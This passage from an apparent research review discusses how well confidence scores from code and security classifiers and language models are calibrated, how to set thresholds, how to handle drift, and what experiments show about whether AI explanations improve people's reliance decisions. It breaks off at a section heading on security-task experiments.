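The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

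Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower values are better for both measures. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a correct one adds 0.0025.

Well-calibrated scores are not always useful. Suppose one tool gives every alert a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of its alerts are correct. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help a practitioner choose between alerts. A second tool gives half its alerts a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of those are correct. It gives the other half 0.3, and 30% of those are correct. Its ECE is also zero and its overall precision is also 60%, but its scores separate the alerts that are probably correct from the doubtful ones. This difference gives the second tool a better (lower) Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24 for the first.

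### Accepting only the surest predictions

Selective prediction means letting a classifier decide the cases it is sure of and passing the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing a classifier's errors against the cost of rejecting cases. Later researchers describe the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides, and risk, its error rate on those cases. For the 100 alerts above, the trade-off is:

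| Accept alerts with scores of at least | Coverage | Error rate among accepted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 44% |

When the error rate is plotted against coverage, a useful score gives a curve that starts low on the left and rises to the overall error rate on the right. The tool that always gives 0.6 would produce a flat line at 40%. A practitioner should look mainly at the left end, which shows how often the tool is wrong when it is most confident.

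*ObliVul* (2026) reports that a vulnerability detector's accuracy rose with its confidence on 422 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul, and suggests that analysts inspect high-confidence predictions quickly and concentrate on the rest. However, the confidence scores combined the detector's outputs for both versions of each function. A developer facing an alert has only one version, so the result probably overstates how reliable the score they see would be.

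A team also has to decide where to set the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that tests each possible threshold on cases with known answers. It calculates the error rate among the accepted cases and adds a margin for chance, which gives an upper estimate of the error rate. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this estimate within the team's target.

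Showing that a tool meets a strict target takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, a team would need to show that fewer than 0.5% of dismissed alerts were real before it could dismiss alerts unchecked. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 600 dismissed alerts in its test set, even if none of them turned out to be real. The result would apply to future alerts only if they resembled those in the test set.

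### Thirteen signals on seven code models

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether such scores help in deciding when to accept a model's prediction about code and when to defer. They trained seven models to detect vulnerabilities in the Devign dataset and to predict defects in programs from CodeChef, a programming competition site. Three of the models are small (CodeBERT, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT), and the other four have 3 to 7 billion parameters (StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B).

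They calculated 13 uncertainty signals for each model. Five use the class probabilities directly, such as the highest probability or its lead over the next one. Two come from information theory, including entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. The other six measure disagreement, either between repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off or between separately trained copies.

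The researchers then recalibrated each signal in three ways, using validation data separate from the test data. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number. Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and each step assigns one value to a range of scores.

They measured selective prediction with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the average accuracy on accepted predictions as the model rejects more and more of its least confident ones.

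| | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 27,318 | 33,822 |
| Classes | Vulnerable, clean | No defect, wrong output, timeout, runtime error |
| Accuracy of the models | 59.6% to 64.3% | 76.2% to 85.4% |
| ECE before recalibration | 1.8% to 48.7% | Up to 72.1% |
| AUARC for most signals | 0.681 to 0.754 | 0.885 to 0.927 |

Recalibration usually reduced ECE sharply. For vulnerability detection, Platt scaling often lowered it to 0.4–8.6%, and isotonic regression to 0.9–4.2%. Temperature scaling was unreliable and raised the ECE of CodeBERT's ordinary confidence score from 14.6% to 20.3%.

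Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of CodeBERT's entropy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but left its AUARC near 0.754. Random ordering would have given about 0.63, CodeBERT's overall accuracy, and ranking every correct prediction above every wrong one would have given about 0.92. CodeBERT's signals therefore ordered its predictions better than chance, but achieved less than half of the possible improvement over random ordering.

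Recalibration mostly preserves the order of the scores. Suppose it lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.70 and a score of 0.80 to 0.62. The first prediction still ranks above the second, so a team that accepts the 20% of predictions with the highest scores accepts the same ones as before, including the same mistakes. Many confidence signals also rank cases identically even before recalibration. With only two classes, the highest probability, its lead over the other probability and the entropy all depend on the same number.

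Isotonic regression can make decisions harder through what Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. If 300 predictions with different scores fall on the same step of the staircase, they all receive the same new score. A team that can accept only 100 of them must then choose arbitrarily, although the original scores would have ranked them.

The Brier scores for vulnerability detection were also close to those that uninformative confidence values would produce. After recalibration, most were between 0.215 and 0.236. A classifier that was right 62% of the time and always gave a confidence of 0.62 would score about 0.236.

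Recalibration still helps a practitioner who compares scores with a fixed threshold. If an overconfident scanner gives many alerts a score of 0.95 and only 75% of them are real, recalibration would lower those scores to 0.75. The practitioner would then check those alerts instead of acting on them at once, making fewer mistakes but doing more checking. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend that teams set a limit on the errors they most want to avoid, such as vulnerable functions accepted as safe, and then choose the threshold that accepts the most predictions within that limit.

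The exact figures are weak evidence about the large models of 2026, because the biggest model in the experiment had 7 billion parameters. Devign also has many wrong labels, so some predictions counted as errors were probably right. Calibration depends on the base rate too, and about half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable. If a score of 0.9 is accurate at that base rate, the odds that the function is vulnerable are 9 to 1. In PrimeVul, which has 32 harmless functions for every vulnerable one, the same score would correspond to odds of 9 to 32, or a chance of about 22%.

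For large models too, any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same predictions at the top. A larger model can therefore do better at selective prediction only if its original scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones more often.

### Confidence stated by large language models

Companies often don't give users access to a large model's internal probabilities, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, mathematics, words in well-known texts and facts the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. Larger models were better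 calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it was one of the newer models.

These questions were not about code, and other research suggests that good calibration may not transfer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) cites findings that the advantage of larger models depends on the task.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) directly measured models' stated confidence in the security of code. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote Python programs for 100 security-critical tasks, then estimated the probability that each program was secure. The researchers counted a program as secure if it passed its functional tests and resisted the test attacks.

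| | ECE | Insecure programs with a confidence of at least 0.8, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 38.3% |

When the models wrote security patches for whole projects, all three had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.7. Between 70% and 83% of the patches were insecure but had a confidence score of at least 0.8.

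Part of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore judge the security of a broken program correctly and still be counted as overconfident. All three models were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they judged their own code rather than alerts about other people's code.

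Another of their measures had an ECE near zero because it was calculated from the test results themselves. For each task, the researchers generated 20 programs and used the share that passed the security tests as the confidence for all 20. This score cannot distinguish between programs written for the same task, and a practitioner who already had the test results would not need it.

The wording of the question can make a large difference. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system at AWS that writes rules to detect malicious web requests. When the language model gave a general confidence in its own rule, the number was always between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not separate good rules from bad ones. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer two narrower questions:

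- How likely is the rule to miss some of the malicious requests in the vulnerability's description?
- How likely is the rule to target something that merely correlates with the vulnerability?

Garg and colleagues subtracted each answer from 1 and multiplied the results. Answers of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, would give a score of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. On 100 rules, this score ranked a good rule above a bad one 75% of the time, and its ECE was 0.17. They judged the rules by whether more than 70% of the internet addresses they matched were known to be malicious, which is only an approximate test. AWS uses the score to filter out weak rules before a more expensive check and a review by a security engineer, so a wrong score is less dangerous than it would be without those later steps.

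Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also found that looking for faults helps calibration, which was best when the prompt framed the assessment as a search for bugs. Some of the AI agents they tested predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks.

Models can be less accurate when they state higher confidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), language models judged whether images were real or synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7. Still, combining each verdict with its confidence into a single "looks synthetic" score ranked the images better than the accuracy of the verdicts suggested. The models therefore had some useful information but put the cutoff between real and synthetic in the wrong place.

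Fine-tuning can shift a model's threshold for reporting a flaw without improving how well it ranks vulnerable code above safe code. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight language models and 15 fine-tuned versions on 834 samples of Linux kernel code, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. Some models called nearly every sample vulnerable, and others called nearly every sample safe. Fine-tuning changed how readily a model reported a flaw, but the best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance.

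A practitioner should therefore treat a confidence score of 0.9 only as a possible way to sort alerts until someone has compared the tool's scores with the outcomes of its past alerts. A high score also doesn't show that the tool has marked the right line, as the tests of UntrustVul showed.

### When code and attacks change

A comparison with past alerts can also go out of date as attackers change their methods and developers adopt new libraries and coding styles. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android malware classifier whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months after its training data ended. X-LocVul's detector, whose alert threshold was set on older code, flagged none of the vulnerable functions in newer code.

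Researchers call such changes drift. An ordinary confidence score may not reveal drift, because a classifier divides its probability among the classes it learned in training. If those classes are "malware" and "benign", a completely new kind of file still receives a score for each, and the wrong class can get a high score.

Transcend, a system for malware classifiers, adds a separate test of how unusual a file is:

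1. The classifier assigns the file to a class, for example "benign".
2. Transcend calculates how poorly the file fits that class.
3. It compares the result with those for known benign files. The share that fit at least as poorly is the file's *p*-value.
4. If the *p*-value is below a threshold, Transcend rejects the prediction and leaves the file for a person.

If only 2 of 200 known benign files fit the benign class as poorly as the new one, its *p*-value is 0.01, and the prediction would be rejected at a threshold of 0.05. A low *p*-value shows that the file is unusual for its predicted class, but the prediction may still be right.

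*Transcending Transcend* (2020) revisits this approach and criticises the original evaluation, which simulated drift by merging different malware datasets. A system can do well on such a test by detecting differences between the datasets that are unrelated to the passage of time.

Alharbi and Syed plan to derive their measure of fit from the classifier's own maliciousness score. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a new family of malware, that score could look typical of a benign file, and the test would miss the error. CADE instead trains a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers, so that files of the same class end up close together and files of different classes end up far apart. It flags a new file that is far from every known class and identifies the features that account for the distance.

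None of these methods can detect every change. For instance, when researchers break an encryption method, code that uses it becomes vulnerable without changing. A detector that searches for unfamiliar inputs will miss this, so the tool's developers also need to compare recent predictions with confirmed outcomes.

Rejection also creates work, and if drift is severe, a system may reject more files than analysts can examine. Alharbi and Syed's design therefore leaves a flagged file in its place in the priority list and uses the flag to warn the investigator that the score may be unreliable. A separate test compares each week's files with older ones and can prompt the team to reassess the whole model.

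### Matching the threshold to the costs

An accurate score can still lead to poor decisions if a practitioner applies the wrong threshold. Even a 30% chance of an attack justifies an investigation if missing an attack would be much worse than raising a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes that tools for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, recommend a decision based on how harmful each error would be.

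When there is no option to check first, the earlier decision rule makes escalating an alert cheaper than closing it if the chance of an attack is above

*t* = *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, *t* is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, with two classifiers. They treated each record as an alert and simulated three displays:

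- With a plain label, the simulated analyst escalated alerts scoring at least 0.5.
- With a raw confidence score, the analyst demanded at least 0.7.
- With the proposed display, the analyst followed a recommendation to escalate at a calibrated score of 0.09 or more.

| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Plain label | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
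| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Plain label | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed display had by far the lowest total cost, but no real analyst saw any of the displays. The experiment simulated each display as a fixed threshold and assumed that people who see a raw score escalate only at 0.7 or above. It therefore shows that a lower threshold reduces the total cost when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, as the formula predicts. It can't show how much calibration contributed, because no simulated analyst applied the 0.09 threshold to raw scores.

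The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, because the classifier's prediction is uncertain in that range. The rule had no effect in this experiment because those scores were already above the escalation cutoff of 0.09.

The lower threshold also increased the number of false alarms by about half for both classifiers. The cost model assigns the same cost to each false alarm, however many the team already has to investigate. Real analysts may start ignoring recommendations because of the extra false alarms, which a fixed threshold cannot simulate. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study in which 40 students and practitioners would triage the same alerts with all three displays, but they leave it to future work.

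## Experiments on reliance outside security

A faithful, well-supported explanation may not improve people's decisions. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Most of these experiments use everyday tasks, such as judging the price of a used car or checking a news claim, because it is easy to recruit participants for them.

### Deciding, seeing the advice and deciding again

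In the standard design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Some participants also see an explanation, and the researchers compare them with participants who saw only the AI's answer. Since the researchers know the correct answers, they can tell whether each change of answer was an improvement.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this design in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe them as follows:

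- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and can change each answer after seeing the AI's. On 40 questions, she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 28 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.7. On another 20, she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.4. On the other 40 they agree, correctly on 30 and wrongly on 10, and she keeps those answers.

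Ana switches to the AI's answer 70% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, which means she rejects wrong advice 40% of the time. Her rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice add up to 1.1. They would add up to about 1 for somebody who switched at random, so Ana is barely better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

Ben and Carla give the same first answers as Ana but respond to the advice differently:

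| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers that agree with the AI | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28/40 = 0.7 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 80% | 66% |
| Ben | 36/40 = 0.9 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 80% | 82% |
| Carla | 40/40 = 1.0 | 0/20 = 0 | 100% | 70% |

Ana and Ben switch equally often and agree with the AI equally often, so neither measure shows that Ben is much better at judging advice. Final accuracy can also be misleading. Carla always follows the AI, so she never catches its mistakes, but she gets more answers right than Ana because the AI is right 70% of the time.

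Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that they defined it in three ways. Ten used Schemmer's rates. Another ten used a traditional definition, which counts accepting any wrong answer from the AI as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. By that definition, Ana over-relied on 22 of the AI's 30 mistakes, including the 10 that she had made herself before seeing the advice. Schemmer's rates leave those 10 out because the AI did not change her mind. The remaining two experiments measured "dominance", meaning whether the AI's influence on people did good or harm.

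The shared mistakes matter in security because a flaw stays in the code when a scanner raises no alert on a vulnerable function and the developer also sees nothing wrong with it. Schemmer's rates do not count these cases.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, explain that this order encourages people to think for themselves, while people who see the AI's answer immediately can anchor on it. A security tool usually shows its alert before the practitioner has studied the code. Much of the research may therefore understate how readily practitioners would accept a wrong alert.

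Experiments that show the advice immediately are closer to that situation, but researchers can't use them to calculate Schemmer's rates because participants don't answer before seeing the advice. Researchers instead measure how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another variation, which reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to measure what the explanation adds.

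### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust the AI would be easier, and their answers do predict some behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants who trusted the AI more also followed it more often, and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants. But a trust rating does not show whether a person who follows the AI more often is accepting more of its right answers, more of its wrong answers, or both.

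General questionnaires can also miss differences in how well the AI performs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in participants' trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their scores on a later trust questionnaire.

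Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were so strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that people may not have distinguished between the questions. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which lesions were cancerous.

### Faithful highlights, random highlights and no highlights

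The clearest conflict between stated trust and behaviour comes from an experiment on explanation quality. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked participants to judge whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then again with a classifier's predictions on the screen. The analysis covered 286 people.

The researchers used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. They made the worst one by training a copy of the best on reversed labels. Each participant saw one classifier with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. To check the faithful highlights, the researchers deleted every word except the four highlighted ones and ran the classifier again. It gave the same prediction at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% when they kept four random words instead.

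Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust. Every version of the 97% accurate classifier scored higher than every version of the 76% accurate one, and the 3% accurate classifier scored lowest with every kind of highlight. Highlights never raised stated trust. For the 76% accurate classifier, faithful highlights left trust unchanged at 2.6, and random highlights lowered it to 2.2.

Behaviour with the 97% classifier was different:

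| Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a right prediction | Switched to a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of the opportunities to switch. People with faithful highlights reported less trust in the classifier than people without highlights, but they were six times as likely to switch from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. In Schemmer's terms, faithful highlights raised relative AI reliance slightly, from 0.26 to 0.32, and cut relative self-reliance from 0.94 to 0.64.

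The gap between 6% and 36% is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The 97% accurate classifier made at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each version had only about 32 participants, so the gap reflects the answers of roughly ten people. The 76% accurate classifier made three or four mistakes per participant, which gives a firmer measurement. With that classifier, people switched to wrong predictions 11% to 13% of the time, whichever highlights they saw. Faithful highlights did not help people catch mistakes with either classifier.

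### Results from 2020 to 2024

Several earlier experiments had raised the same doubt. In one, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people predict income with an AI's help. According to Cau and Spano, participants followed the AI's predictions more often when its confidence scores were high, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that showing the scores made the final decisions more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), the study found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

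Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing techniques, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. The techniques reduced over-reliance but required more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues then showed in maze experiments that an explanation can also reduce over-reliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

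In a meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations had no further effect on average. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in another meta-analysis and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Both findings can be true, as Ana's results show. She improved from 50% to 66% with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 70%.

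In the more recent experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to influence reliance had a positive effect in seven cases, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. These counts include both aids and circumstances that make decisions harder, so they don't measure how well explanations work. Cognitive forcing and second opinions had positive effects, while difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI had negative ones. Highlighted features, similar past cases and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, but one kind of explanation, which presents the AI's reasoning as a logical deduction, had a positive effect.

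The experiments in the review also differ greatly from professional work. Twenty of the 22 used novices, almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one.

### Written explanations and a small gain in accuracy

Language models can easily add fluent reasons to any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons help people make predictions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

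The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants with neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, which is less certain than the main result, Marusich and colleagues found that much of this increase came from following wrong predictions. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people's decisions, possibly because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

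Mishra and colleagues did find that explanations improved accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which increased accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The result was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval running from no change to a 33% increase in the odds.

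| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations therefore improved accuracy by making people follow correct advice more often, but participants became no better at catching incorrect advice. The small drop in the second row could be due to chance.

The gain depends on how often the AI is right. Following right advice rose by 4.7 points and rejecting wrong advice fell by 2.3, so the overall change in accuracy was

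0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points.

If only 30% of the advice had been right and people had reacted in the same way, the change would have been 0.30 × 4.7 − 0.70 × 2.3, a loss of about 0.2 points. For the imaginary scanner whose alerts are right 15% of the time, the loss would be about 1.3 points. People might follow such a poor tool less readily, and the 2.3-point fall is uncertain. Still, an explanation that mainly makes people more likely to agree with the tool is worth much less when most alerts are false.

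The participants would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted all of the advice, but the four groups in the experiment scored between 62% and 67%. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

### Agreement between two AI verdicts

Mishra and colleagues also tested a different kind of transparency. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others saw all three.

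When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing both led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and to reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had set the combined verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. When the two verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

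Agreement between sources can be evidence if they make different mistakes. Here all the verdicts came from one model, which could repeat the same error each time. A practitioner who sees two language models classify an alert as genuine has similar reason for caution if the models were trained on much the same data.

### Why explanations make people more agreeable

This may be because people respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. When complying had larger consequences, the effect disappeared and people paid attention to whether the reason made sense. This suggests that low-stakes experiments may exaggerate how easily explanations sway professionals.

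Explanations may also draw attention away from the case. Mishra and colleagues cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for opposing effects of explanations in one experiment. They asked 200 people to classify prices using an AI's predictions, with or without explanations showing which features had influenced each prediction. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more of its wrong answers.

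These opposing effects could explain why explanations so often make no difference on average. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants reported their own feelings of transparency, trust and responsibility, so other differences between participants could explain the links between those feelings and their decisions.

### Evidence that people can inspect

The participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment were much better at telling right advice from wrong. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and how certain the AI was. They could accept the verdict or do more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI used for each verdict.

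In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37 points. In the used-car experiment, people without explanations followed 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 10 points. The gaps differ partly because the tasks were different and because the fact-checkers could ask for more research instead of having to choose the opposite verdict. But the fact-checkers also had documents to check, which they named as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source.

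The type of explanation had no significant effect on which verdicts people accepted, but it did affect how much they read. Of the participants without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. The explanations seem to have replaced some reading without making decisions noticeably worse. That could help a busy analyst, but it would be dangerous if the explanation was wrong about the evidence.

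Warren and colleagues could not measure how much the documents themselves helped, because every participant had access to them. Convenience probably mattered, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while only 10% to 28% of people followed the links in earlier studies that kept the evidence on other websites.

### Explaining what would change the answer

Cau and Spano compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with 288 people, who each decided on eight loan applications. Some had no AI, and some saw only its prediction, confidence and accuracy. The others also saw one of four explanations:

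- similar past applications;
- the features that had influenced the prediction;
- a rule that the application met;
- a counterfactual, which describes a change to the application that would reverse the prediction, such as a higher income.

Feature explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other forms of AI help. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, participants who saw counterfactuals followed it more often and found the decision less demanding.

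This gain does not fit neatly with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help by letting people verify answers, because a counterfactual does not prove that somebody will repay a loan. The counterfactual may have helped people judge how close an application was to the borderline. The benefit that Cau and Spano report came from accepting correct predictions, and an explanation that helps with that will not necessarily help people catch wrong ones.

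### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

If explanations make people more willing to accept advice, a tool could show explanations only to people who are too sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Each participant worked through 30 problems in the standard design. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

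Trust strongly influenced the doctors' decisions. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then adjusted what the AI displayed based on the participant's last trust rating. The displays included supporting explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's answer, and counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong.

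| Trust rating | What the AI added | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%; accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%; accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Below 5 | A 10-second "AI is thinking" message | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | A 10-second pause before the final answer | Over-reliance fell |

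The figures cover only decisions in which the participant initially disagreed with the AI. The ranges cover three experiments, two with science questions and one with diagnoses. The researchers tested the message and the pause only on science questions.

Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. The doctors made less accurate decisions with constant supporting explanations than with no explanations. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-explanations also left people with high trust worse off. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see explanations every time encounter many misleading ones and stop taking them seriously.

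These are among the largest benefits in recent experiments, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. The comparisons at moments of low or high trust are also not fully randomized, because the explanations a person has already seen can affect their trust.

The method would be hard to copy in a security tool. The participants rated their trust after every decision, and when the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour, the estimates were too inaccurate to use. The participants also learned at once whether the AI had been right. A developer who dismisses a real alert may not find out for months, if ever, so their trust could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the tool's record. The 10-second pause is easier to copy, since a tool could require it for every decision with serious consequences. However, Srinivasan and Thomason tested it only at moments of high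 trust.

### Where explanations improved decisions

Some of the benefits came from people following an AI that was better at the task than they were. In the used-car experiment, any display that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even a display with no information about the car. Such a result is little help in predicting what would happen with a tool whose alerts are usually wrong. For that, a team would need to know how common right and wrong alerts are and how people respond to each.

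People caught more mistakes under certain conditions. In the maze tasks, they could quickly check the explanation against the walls. Counter-explanations gave them reasons to doubt the answer, which ordinary explanations leave out. Cognitive forcing and pauses added no new information but made people spend time on the problem before accepting the AI's answer. A list of influential features or a fluent argument for the AI's answer usually gave people neither an easy way to check it nor a reason to try.

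The tasks in these experiments may make explanations look less useful than they could be for code. Nobody can confirm from a short list of facts that a student will pass a course or that a borrower will repay a loan, so participants would still have to guess even with a perfect account of the AI's reasons. A developer can often determine whether hostile text can change a database command by reading the code or running it, and an explanation that points to the right place could save some of that work.

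That advantage depends on the developer having the skill and time to check, and experiments with novices cannot show whether professionals would check. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's trial had the relevant training, but they still made worse decisions when every diagnosis came with an argument in its favour.

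## Experiments with security tasks

Security practitioners may be better at noticing when an explanation is wrong, because they have training that most participants in experiments on everyday tasks lack. Few experiments have tested this. Chowdhury and Tanvir say there is little research on how the design of AI security tools affects analysts' decisions. Some existing studies recorded only what people said about a tool.

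### Blocking malicious domains

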